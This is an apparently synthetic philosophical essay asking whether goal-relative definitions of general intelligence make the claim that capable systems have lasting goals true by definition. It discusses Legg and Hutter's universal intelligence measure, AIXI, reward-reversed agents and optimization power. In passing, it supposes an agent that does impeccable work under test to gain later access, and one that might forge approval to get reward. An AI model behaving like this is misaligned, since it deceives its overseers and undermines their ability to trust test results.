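# Goal-relative definitions of general intelligence and whether they beg the question

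## What is the claim, and what would make it true by definition?

General intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to do well at many different kinds of task rather than at one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to define it more exactly. Goal-relative definitions tie it to success at achieving goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at a much-quoted definition of this kind: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

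Some arguments about advanced AI rest on a further thesis, that a generally capable system must have goals of its own that persist across contexts and guide what it does in each. Here, "the claim" means this thesis, and a "cross-context goal" is a goal of this kind. Because the definition of general intelligence already contains the word "goals", a reader may wonder whether the claim is a discovery about machines or merely follows from the definition's wording.

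The example of a hired translator shows why it matters whether the claim is true. A client sends her a contract, she translates it into French, and the job ends when she delivers it. If her only aims at work are the ones clients give her, then anything that goes wrong happens within a particular job. She may mistranslate a clause or, worse, flawlessly translate a fraudulent letter. Clients and regulators can deal with these problems one job at a time, by checking her work and controlling who may hire her for what.

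If she had a lasting wish for a certain political party to win power, she would bring it to every job. She might soften a phrase in one document, keep a copy of another because it could be useful next year, and do impeccable work on a trial piece because it leads to more sensitive papers. A client who checked one commission would learn little about the next, and good conduct under test would be weak evidence of good conduct later. A machine in her place would raise the same worries, so precautions that suit a system whose goals end with each task would probably not be enough for one that keeps the same goal across tasks.

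The suspicion about the definition concerns a short argument:

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. This system is generally intelligent.
3. So this system has goals across a wide range of environments.

An "environment" is any setting, game or problem that a system might face. To illustrate the "wide range", Legg and Hutter say that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their contrast is about what each could still do and doesn't depend on whether either wanted to win.

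The argument's conclusion is the claim applied to one machine, and it looks like a prediction of how that machine will behave. But the only evidence for it is whatever persuaded people that the machine is generally intelligent, which might be only a long list of good test results. How to infer goals from test results depends on what "goals" means.

### Four senses of "goal"

A scoring rule is the standard of success in a task, set by whoever designs or evaluates the task. For example, an examiner who grades translators might deduct a set number of points for each omission and each wrong tense. The translator need not share this standard or even know it, and the examiner could apply it to the output of a phrase-matching program that nobody would say has aims.

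Writers on AI slide easily into this thin use of the word. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, first describe a view on which a system is intelligent because it can achieve a wide range of goals. When they write down what they mean by generality, the goals have gone:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $Q$ is a probability distribution over tasks, $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $E_G(M)$ is $M$'s expected score on a task drawn from $Q$. An evaluator can estimate $E_G(M)$ without any opinion about $M$'s goals.

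An assigned goal is one that somebody gives a system for a single task. "Put this contract into French by Friday" is the translator's assigned goal, and it ends when she delivers the translation. Unlike the marking scheme, it guides her work, because she reads it and follows it. An assigned goal can also differ from the scoring rule, as when a client asks for a version that reads well but the examiner deducts points for every departure from the original wording.

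Suppose next that the translator's colleague notices that she nearly always picks the formal French "vous" where the English would allow either form. He says, "She prefers to be formal," and correctly predicts what she will use in her next letter. This is an ascribed preference, which an observer attributes to someone because it helps to predict their behaviour. She may never have thought about it, and it may just be a habit from her training. The colleague could say the same of a translation program with the same tendency. Because the pattern holds across many jobs, it is easy to mistake for something deeper.

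Her wish to see the party win is a cross-context goal because it is her own, not a client's, and it guides what she does in many separate contexts. It will also lead her to do different things in different jobs, such as softening a phrase in one and keeping a copy in another, whereas her habit of writing "vous" always produces the same word.

A translator can be graded under a marking scheme, work on a commission, have a predictable habit and pursue a political ambition, all at once. In ordinary English, we can use "goal" for at least three of these, and something close to it for the habit. This ambiguity can make the numbered argument look better than it is.

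### Equivocation, invalid inference and begging the question

Someone equivocates when a word changes its meaning between one step of an argument and another. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, "the end of life" is death in one premise and happiness in the other, so the argument concludes that death is happiness. The numbered argument may equivocate on "goals". If the word means scoring rules in the definition and cross-context goals in the conclusion, the argument is no better than saying that a translator who can pass examinations under ten marking schemes must have ten ambitions. Writing out each sense in full shows that the conclusion doesn't follow: "General intelligence is the ability to score well under the rules of many tasks; this system has that ability; so it carries goals of its own from task to task."

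Holding the meaning of "goals" fixed removes the equivocation, but the inference may still be invalid. If "goals" means assigned goals throughout, the premises establish that the system can achieve assigned goals in many environments, but not that it has any. A translator between commissions, for example, is as able as ever but has nothing to translate. Having some goal in each environment also does not imply having the same goal in all of them, just as every client could set the translator a deadline without all of them setting the same one.

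A defender could close these gaps by adding a premise, for instance that anything able to achieve goals in many environments has cross-context goals of its own. This would make the argument valid, but the new premise is nearly the same as the claim, so it gives someone who doubts the claim no reason to accept it. The defender would be begging the question, that is, assuming the conclusion in a premise.

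This last fault differs in kind from the others because the conclusion does follow from the premises. Suber (1994), in *Question-Begging Under A Non-Foundational Model of Argument*, describes such arguments as formally valid but rationally unpersuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies accordingly treats the fault as epistemic, a failure to give grounds for belief, rather than as a mistake in logic. The line is hard to draw, since the premises of any valid argument together already commit one to the conclusion. *Pathological Circularity* argues that all good arguments are weakly circular, and that an argument begs the question when it relies on an assumption its audience cannot accept without further argument. The charge therefore depends partly on the audience. Two people who both believe that capable systems have lasting goals can use that belief as a premise between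 themselves without begging the question.

The assumption can also be built into a key term, which is the case that matters most for definitions. The encyclopedia's example is the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it involves murdering people. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but whether an execution is murder is the point in dispute. "Generally intelligent" could work the same way if it meant able to achieve goals that the system itself has and carries from one context to another. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes a similar one by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, for whom intelligence is "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Anyone who calls a machine intelligent in Sternberg's sense has already assumed that it wants things. A doubter could watch the system pass every test and still have no reason to accept the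 step "This system is generally intelligent", because accepting it would mean accepting that the system wants something.

How people treat counterexamples is a good sign of whether they have made the claim true by definition. A Sacramento State teaching handout on question-begging gives the example of Butch, who maintains that everyone with a good sense of humour likes his jokes. When Barb doesn't like them, he concludes that her sense of humour is lousy, and his evidence is that she doesn't like his jokes. Suppose a system handles contracts, chemistry and chess but shows no sign of a goal that outlasts the task. Someone who treats the claim as a fact about machines has to take this system seriously as a possible counterexample. If they deny that it is *generally* intelligent only because it lacks lasting goals, they are begging the question as Butch did.

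A critic can't make both charges against the same reading of the numbered argument. The argument equivocates only if "goals" has a thin meaning in the definition and a rich one in the conclusion, and it begs the question through that word only if the meaning is rich in both places. Each fault needs a different repair.

### Kinds of definition

Defenders may rightly reply that people are free to define their terms as they like, but what follows from a definition depends on what kind of definition it is.

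A descriptive definition aims to report how people use a word, so bad fit with usage counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several grades of fit, including extensional adequacy, which requires that a definition have no actual counterexamples, and intensional adequacy, which requires that it have no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since someone else might have held the office first. For most of the history of the word "intelligent", the clearest cases were people, who carry goals from one job to the next. A definition that included cross-context goals might therefore fit every case anyone had met and still fail for a possible machine. Usage that developed around people is poor evidence about that machine.

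A defender might answer that the definition is meant to describe general intelligence itself, not the meaning of the term, just as chemists discovered what gold is. That aim is legitimate, but chemists made their discovery by examining gold. Someone who says that lasting goals are part of the nature of general intelligence would likewise have to examine capable systems rather than infer the claim from a definition.

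A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word, whether or not anyone has used the word that way before. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given this definition, raimexes are rational, and no observation could show otherwise. But the definition doesn't help settle whether any raimexes exist, or whether the neighbour's cat is one. Logicians call the relevant condition conservativeness. It requires that any sentence that doesn't contain the new word, and can be proved using the definition, could already be proved without it. A mere stipulation should not, for example, let anyone establish new things about the moon.

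Given this condition, stipulating a definition of "generally intelligent" cannot help the numbered argument show that a particular machine has cross-context goals. Suppose the term means both succeeding at a wide range of tasks and having cross-context goals. The claim is then true by definition, but one must show that a machine has such goals before calling it generally intelligent. Suppose instead that the term means only succeeding at a wide range of tasks. Tests can then show that a machine is generally intelligent, but it follows that the machine has cross-context goals only if there is some independent reason to think that whatever succeeds at a wide range of tasks also has them.

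Most serious definitions of intelligence fall between report and stipulation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for turning a vague concept into an exact one for some purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A standard case is the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which requires a body to orbit the Sun, to be massive enough to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition kept eight planets and excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. Legg and Hutter's procedure looks like explication too, since they extracted common features from the psychologists' definitions and turned them into a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines.

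Explications need care because they bring in unintended consequences. Set theorists define the ordered pair $\langle x, y\rangle$ as the set $\{\{x\}, \{x, y\}\}$. As intended, this makes two pairs identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. It also implies that $x$ is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary meaning of a pair. Mathematicians accept this as a harmless by-product, but they would be wrong to present it as a discovery about pairs. If an exact definition of intelligence implies that every intelligent system has a goal, we have to ask whether the implication comes from the original concept or from the formalism used to make it exact.

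The philosopher Peter Strawson made a more general objection to Carnap: replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. This seems too strong as an objection to all explication, and astronomers' definition of "planet" is a fair counterexample. But the objection has force here, because people who worry about capable machines want to know what those machines will do, and a theorem about a newly defined quantity helps them only if someone connects the quantity to the machines.

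Part of the disagreement may be only about words. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, retells William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but once they separate two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to dispute. Two people's dispute would likewise be verbal if they agreed on everything a translation system does and will do, and differed only over whether something without aims of its own should be called "intelligent". But if one of them expects the system to carry some purpose over from one contract it translates to the next, and the other does not, they disagree about the system, and they can say so without using the word "intelligence".

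## What does Legg and Hutter's definition say about an agent's goals?

Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want from life, so the goals are those of the person being assessed. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition doesn't specify whose goals an intelligent agent achieves. The mathematical definition they built on it puts the goals in the environment, although the highest-scoring agent makes this less clear-cut.

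### From seventy definitions to one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Most of them treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment. They connect it with the agent's success by some goal or objective, and with its ability to adapt when objectives and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these common features into their one-sentence definition.

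Only 11 of the 71 definitions in the collection use the word "goal". It appears in none of the 18 collective definitions, two of the psychologists' 35, and nine of the AI researchers' 18, including Legg and Hutter's own. Dictionary definitions tend to mention learning, understanding and applying knowledge instead.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter explain why their definition includes goals. Of the ten definitions of human intelligence they work from, only Sternberg's uses the word "goal". The others mention abilities like solving new problems, adapting to circumstances and profiting by experience. Legg and Hutter reason that success or profit implies some objective, and they leave open what it is.

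This inference is sound if "objective" means a standard of success, since nobody can solve a problem unless something counts as a solution. But the standard need not be the solver's own, just as the marking scheme was not the translator's. So the step from the psychologists' definitions to "goals" introduces only scoring rules.

### The formula

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. Legg and Hutter don't limit what can implement the rule, and their examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ and a human pushing buttons. The environment, $\mu$, takes the history and gives a probability to each possible next perception. A perception consists of an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1.

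In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

To say how well an agent does in one environment, we have to add up its rewards, and this raises a question about time. One agent might quickly settle for 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round from there on. Which is better depends on how much the long run matters. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor, but this builds in a planning horizon, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. The authors instead admit only environments whose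 rewards can never total more than 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then simply its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

For the "wide range", they take every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. The authors give simpler ones more weight, because they want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses. People who have to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. Its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its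 values over the set $E$ of all these environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

This measure has the same form as the average score over tasks that Dhar and colleagues use, with weights set by simplicity. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program computes $K$ in general, but it allows comparisons between simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. An agent that only records which actions earned reward after each observation would score higher. One that also remembers its previous action does better still, because it can learn to alternate between two actions when alternating is rewarded. Looking ahead also helps. In another example, climbing a playground slide earns no reward, but sliding down earns more than resting at the bottom, so an agent that considers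 only the next reward never climbs.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, achieves the maximum score. It first assigns each environment a probability proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$. As it receives perceptions, it shifts probability towards the environments that made those perceptions more likely. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

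No agent can score higher than AIXI, because $\Upsilon$ and AIXI use the same calculation. $\Upsilon$ averages an agent's total reward over all environments, with weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. AIXI chooses its actions to maximize its expected total reward, using those same weights as its initial probabilities. Legg and Hutter say the two match because they derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

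AIXI is best on average, but not in every environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. Hibbard would not advise riding in a car driven by AIXI, and agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth would do better here.

### The goal in a narrow and a broad sense

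No symbol in the formula stands for a goal that the agent has. When Legg and Hutter match the formula to their one-sentence definition, they say that $\pi$ represents the agent, $V$ represents its ability to achieve, and the goal is only implicit in the environment.

Legg and Hutter asked how an agent could know what its goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would be limited to one. People can explain goals to one another in words, but this hardly works even with a dog. So Legg and Hutter turned to reward, much as animal trainers do. A trainer might give a dog treats for sitting on Monday and for fetching a ball on Tuesday. The dog's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it is always after treats, but flexible in the broad sense that the trainer decides what earns them. They say the same about their agent. Its goal is always to maximise reward, but the reward may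 come from winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

The flexible goal is a scoring rule, since it is part of the environment's description and the agent may know nothing about it at first. It also works rather like an assigned goal, because the agent can learn from the reward signal what counts as success. It need not last beyond the environment. Only the fixed goal of maximising reward could be a cross-context goal.

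But the formula doesn't require the fixed goal either. Legg and Hutter write that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, but their formula only adds up the reward that the agent gets. They are explicit about this when they discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. If such a machine had a very high $\Upsilon$, they say, it could solve a huge range of problems, and they wouldn't care how. Such a table would get a great deal of reward, but it would be odd to say that it had reward as its goal.

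Legg and Hutter considered placing the goal inside the agent. They note that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. But an agent with full control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum, which would make the measure meaningless. They think the most accurate model would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment for convenience. They had already reasoned this way in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

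Legg and Hutter's worry applies to any measure of ability, since we would learn little from exam marks if candidates could mark their own papers. A person's goal can be her own even if she doesn't control it, as with the goal of avoiding pain. But the measure works only because the agent does not decide what counts as success, so it is a poor source of evidence about the agent's own aims.

### Intelligence with no objective

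Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, or without any desire to use its intelligence. But they say its intelligence would then be unobservable and, more importantly, "of no practical consequence". They are interested in a concrete kind of intelligence that takes effect when an agent actively pursues an objective.

Legg and Hutter are right that nobody can judge an agent's ability while it does nothing, but a tester can give it something to do. For example, anyone who wants to know how good an idle translator is can send her a page to translate. The objective is the sender's, and she need not keep it after she finishes the page. Observing intelligence therefore requires an objective during the test, whether it comes from the agent or the tester.

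The point about practical consequences is weaker. A very capable system that had no objective of its own and did whatever anybody asked would have enormous practical consequences, which would depend on who was asking. Legg and Hutter could answer that the system has an objective once it takes up a request. That's fair, but that objective is assigned, and we can't infer the next request from it.

An agent that has the ability but won't use it is a harder case. Suppose the translator hates examinations and hands in a blank page. An examiner couldn't tell from the blank page that she knows French. Legg and Hutter mention a related difficulty with animals. When a tester uses food to show an animal what to do, the animal may fail because it can't solve the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is. It may also not be hungry. A test based on reward measures ability and willingness together,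 so a low score is weak evidence of inability. If high scorers tend to seek reward, that is partly because the test detects ability through reward-seeking.

Legg and Hutter set aside agents without objectives, but they don't argue that such agents can't exist. They adopted this restriction because of what they wanted to study, so their definition isn't evidence that every capable system has an objective.

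### A toy case

To simplify the infinite sum, suppose there are only three environments. In each, the agent repeatedly goes up or down, and receives a total reward of 1 for a perfect record. The first environment rewards going up and has weight 1/4. The second rewards going down and the third rewards alternating, each with weight 1/8.

| Agent | "Up" pays (1/4) | "Down" pays (1/8) | Alternating pays (1/8) | Score |
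|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Always goes up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Quick learner that avoids reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The quick learner misses a little reward in each environment while it finds out which actions produce it. Its score is $\frac{1}{4}(0.9) + \frac{1}{8}(0.9) + \frac{1}{8}(0.9) = 0.45$.

The agent that always goes up has the same preference in every environment. It gets the top score in the environment that suits it, but overall it does no better than an agent that chooses by coin flip. One might object that always going up is more like the translator's habit of writing "vous" than like her political ambition, since the agent does the same thing everywhere.

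The reward-avoiding agent is an answer to this objection. It works out which actions are rewarded as fast as the learner does, then avoids them. It goes down where going up is rewarded, up where going down is rewarded, and repeats the same move where alternating is rewarded. It skilfully pursues one consistent aim by different means, yet gets the lowest score in the table.

So a lasting aim is not enough for a high score, and one that conflicts with reward lowers the score. But some aims conflict with reward only rarely. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment where reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so any agent could follow its own preferences there without lowering its score. An agent could also pursue a private aim only in environments with a combined weight of 0.001 and match the quick learner in the rest. Its score would be at most 0.001 lower. An agent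 can therefore score very high with or without a cross-context goal of this kind.

### Is the pursuit of reward a cross-context goal?

A defender of the claim might say that the high scorers share a goal, namely reward. AIXI is the best example. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an agent whose utility function, the quantity it acts to increase, is the reward it gets from the environment. Nobody has to assign AIXI this goal again in each environment, and the goal leads it to go up in one and down in another. The translator's political ambition differed from her habits in the same way.

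One answer is that "get reward" has almost no content. If the translator's only aim from job to job were to give each client what he asked for, that aim would never make her soften a phrase to help a party. This answer is limited because AIXI's aim is closer to getting paid than to satisfying the client. The two aims are equivalent in the formula, where reward is the only standard of success, but outside it someone who cares only about payment might forge the client's approval.

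In the formula, each environment is a separate context. The agent starts each one with an empty history, and nothing it does in one affects what it earns in another. AIXI therefore has no reason to give up reward in one environment to earn more in the next. The translator, by contrast, did impeccable work on a trial piece because doing so would lead to more sensitive papers.

However, a single environment can be any size, and Legg and Hutter discuss the possibility that it is the whole universe. Suppose the translator's entire career is one environment and each job is an episode in it. AIXI in her place would accept poor pay for an early job if this raised its expected total, just as a far-sighted agent climbs the slide without reward in order to slide down. It would treat the trial piece as a way to get better-paid work. I see no good way for a critic of the claim to deny that this is a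 cross-context goal.

But this concession applies only to the best possible agent, AIXI, which pursues reward because Hutter wrote that pursuit into its equations. AIXI is incomputable, so every real machine falls short of it, and machines can fall short in many ways while still scoring well. The quick learner in the toy case needs no interest in anything beyond the game it is playing. The content of the shared aim is also a by-product of the formalism. Legg and Hutter chose reward as the simplest way to tell an agent what to do. If they had chosen written instructions, the top scorers would have shared a tendency to follow instructions.

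Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, give an example of how a design choice can produce what looks like a motive. Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change the behavior of an agent with perfect knowledge of how its environment gives rewards, unless the agent can end the interaction. One should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave immediately if it always pays between −1 and 0. An observer might say that the agent at the first machine wants to keep playing, but this apparent want depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale.

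### Agents that avoid reward

The main subject of Alexander and Hutter's paper is agents like the last one in the table. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every agent $\pi$ then has a dual, $\bar{\pi}$, which responds to each history as $\pi$ would if all the rewards in it had the opposite sign. Every environment $\mu$ likewise has a dual, $\bar{\mu}$, with its rewards reversed. Put the dual agent in the dual environment, and it will act just as the original agent does in the original environment, but for the opposite total:

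$$V_{\bar{\mu}}^{\bar{\pi}} = -V_\mu^\pi$$

For the same to hold for overall scores, an environment and its dual must have equal weight. One way to guarantee this is to use a reference machine on which every program must begin with a keyword that determines whether the machine reverses the rewards. With such a machine, $\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$ for every agent. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

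On the new scale, the quick learner's 0.9 in each toy environment becomes 0.8 and the avoider's 0.1 becomes −0.8, so they score 0.4 and −0.4. The agent that always goes up scores 0, but this is partly luck, because the toy weights favour going up. An agent that always went down would score −0.25. If "up" and "down" had equal weight, and a fourth environment that rewarded repetition balanced the one that rewards alternation, the always-up and always-down agents would both score 0.

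This shows how much the measure depends on the direction of an agent's efforts. Alexander and Hutter describe the dual agent as applying the same ingenuity as the original, but to collecting punishments. If intelligence is ingenuity, it is strange to put the two at opposite ends of the scale. It is also strange to give 0 both to a random-number generator and to an agent that spends every run proving deep theorems that earn no reward. Alexander and Hutter acknowledge that measuring intelligence by average performance may conflict with some everyday uses of the word, and they consider using the absolute value of the score instead. The learner and the avoider would then score the same, so a high score would no longer show that an agent gets reward, let alone wants it.

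Legg and Veness (2011) used the same reversal in a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated environments by sampling random programs, and the first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the rewards. To reduce noise, they ran each program both ways. Agents that act at random then score zero on average. So does any agent that follows its own preference regardless of reward, because it loses in one version what it gains in the other.

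### Who chooses the weights?

How much a fixed preference lowers an agent's score depends on the weights, and therefore on the reference machine. Suppose the environment that rewards "up" had weight 1/2 and the other two had 1/64 each. The agent that always goes up would score 0.5 on the original scale and beat the quick learner, which would score about 0.48.

Hibbard raised the general problem in 2009, and Legg and Veness accept that it is serious in the worst case. They point out that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Jan Leike and Hutter later asked what other properties a reference machine should have, and Alexander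 and Hutter offer their symmetry as one answer. This symmetry removes the difficulty in the toy case, because an agent that ignores reward can never score above 0 on a symmetric machine, however well its preference suits the simplest environments.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, makes the choice of goals explicit. Legg and Hutter's formula combines each goal with an environment and gives the pair a single weight, whereas Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" has one distribution over environments and another over goals. For instance, an evaluator could keep the same building and ask a robot to find the exit, draw a floor plan or switch off the lights, weighting each goal by how often people want it done. This makes it easier to see that the goals come from the evaluation, since the robot may never have had any of them before.

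Goertzel thinks there is more to intelligence than skill in achieving goals. He lists that skill alongside joy, growth and choice as ways to assess intelligent systems. He brings in lasting goals when he explains how practical minds work. On his account, such minds pursue "organismic goals" such as survival and the discovery of new things. This is a thesis about how to build or understand minds, and it needs its own defence however one measures intelligence.

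### Goals that nobody gave in advance

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue instead that environments don't really give rewards. On their reading, some states of the world are just better than others given an agent's goals, so the definition presupposes an agent with clearly defined goals. If they were right, the definition would already contain the agent's own goals.

They are right that reward depends on somebody's standard, and Legg and Hutter agree that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. But the standard can be a trainer's or an examiner's, and nothing in the formula requires it to be the agent's own. It is natural to think of it as the agent's own when the agent is an animal, because the animal had likes and dislikes before any trainer came along.

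Weinbaum and Veitas mainly object that an intelligence restricted to goals given in advance isn't fully general. They also think that inventing a universal goal that included all the others wouldn't help, because whatever an agent did to achieve some goals would work against the rest. For example, going up would work against a goal that rewards going down. In their view, general intelligence begins with forming problems, before any are solved.

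Legg and Hutter's measure already requires an agent to find some problems for itself, because hard environments don't come with a list of sub-problems. An agent at the bottom of the slide, for example, has to discover that climbing is worth the trouble. But the measure doesn't cover deciding what is worth wanting. Someone who thought this a serious omission could add goal formation to the definition. A system that solved every problem people gave it but never raised one of its own would then no longer count as generally intelligent. That would make only part of the claim true by definition. Weinbaum and Veitas describe goals that emerge and settle as agents interact, and a goal that forms this way in one setting may well disappear in the next.

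## Does measuring optimization power assume that the system has goals?

Legg and Hutter kept the goal out of the agent by putting rewards in the environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began with the agent's preferences instead. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed measuring how small a target a system hits among all possible outcomes.

The measure takes two inputs. The first is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. The second is a measure over outcomes, which says how much of the whole space each outcome takes up. When there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. To score an outcome $x$, find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high as $x$, and convert this share into bits:

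$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{share of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

Suppose the eight outcomes are French versions of a letter, arranged from most formal to most familiar, and the translator sends the second most formal. If the ordering favours formality, she scores 2 bits. If we reverse the ordering, the same letter ranks seventh and scores $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. The score changes even though the translator and the letter stay the same, and without an ordering the letter has no score.

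The second input also affects the result. For this input, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If an ordinary translation program would have produced one of the two most formal versions three-quarters of the time, the translator's letter scores only $\log_2(4/3)$, about 0.42 bits. One commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought finding the right default distribution was basically the entire problem.

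In Yudkowsky's wording, the ordering belongs to the agent or optimization process, so taken literally, the measure applies only to things with preferences. But the arithmetic works with any ordering, including one that the system never had. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that either saves or destroys the world. Someone forces it into the right position, which releases a photon of waste heat. We describe this as saving the world because we care about the switch and not the photon. A commenter asked whether another mind might see a photon maximiser that had accidentally hit the switch. The formula can't rule out that interpretation, so we can infer what a system wants from a high score only if we have some other reason to pick one ordering over the rest.

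### One preference or a new one in each domain

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimization power in a single domain, such as Deep Blue had in chess, isn't enough. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. To apply the definition, we need an ordering of outcomes in every domain, and it matters a great deal where these orderings come from.

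Suppose we use one ordering throughout and rank every outcome by how much it helps the translator's favourite party. She scores well when she softens a phrase in one document and when she keeps a useful copy of another. A colleague who gives every client exactly what he asked for gets a middling score, because clients' requests sometimes help the party and sometimes hurt it. Only something whose results serve the same preference in many contexts can score high. The measurement then includes a cross-context preference, so the claim is nearly true by definition. We could instead rank outcomes by how satisfied the client is, but that ordering, like the pursuit of reward, has almost no content of its own.

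We could instead fit a new ordering to the system's behaviour in each domain, but then almost anything can score well. Suppose there are three domains with eight outcomes each, and a system chooses by rolling an eight-sided die. After each roll, an observer writes down an ordering that puts the result first. The system scores 3 bits in each domain, for the maximum total of 9. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described a similar case, a ball that rolls into a large hole more often than into smaller ones. We could infer preferences from the frequencies, but the commenter admitted that scoring the ball against them would be a bit circular.

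An evaluator can instead choose a different ordering for each domain before the system acts. The ordering for chess might put wins first, and the one for translation might put accurate texts first. With these orderings, the die averages about 1.1 bits per domain, or 3.3 of the possible 9. Choosing the orderings in advance removes both the circularity and any reference to the system's own preferences. The orderings are scoring rules, as in universal intelligence.

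In a footnote to *What is Intelligence?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser proposes averaging over a standard distribution of preferences and environments. The distribution would be weighted towards what people care about, so that skill at science would count for more than skill at abstract painting. But his main text describes optimization power as an agent's power to optimize the world "according to its preferences", and uses the term for Legg and Hutter's concept. Their standard of success could be anybody's, whereas the word "its" makes the standard something that the agent wants.

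### Preferences that shorten a description

Yudkowsky knew that one could fit preferences to any outcome after the fact. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Under a preference ordering that ranks it first, the result would count as 30 bits of optimization, which corresponds to odds of about a billion to one.

Yudkowsky answers that we should ascribe preferences only when this shortens our total description of events, including the words we use to state the preferences. Saying that a mind wanted the 30-bit string doesn't shorten the description, because we still have to write down the 30 bits and then add something about the mind. Ascribing preferences to a coin that always lands heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is already shorter than a story about what the coin wants. Ascribing preferences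 is useful when we can't predict each step but can predict a narrow final outcome. For example, a weak player can foresee that she will lose to a good chess program without being able to foresee its moves.

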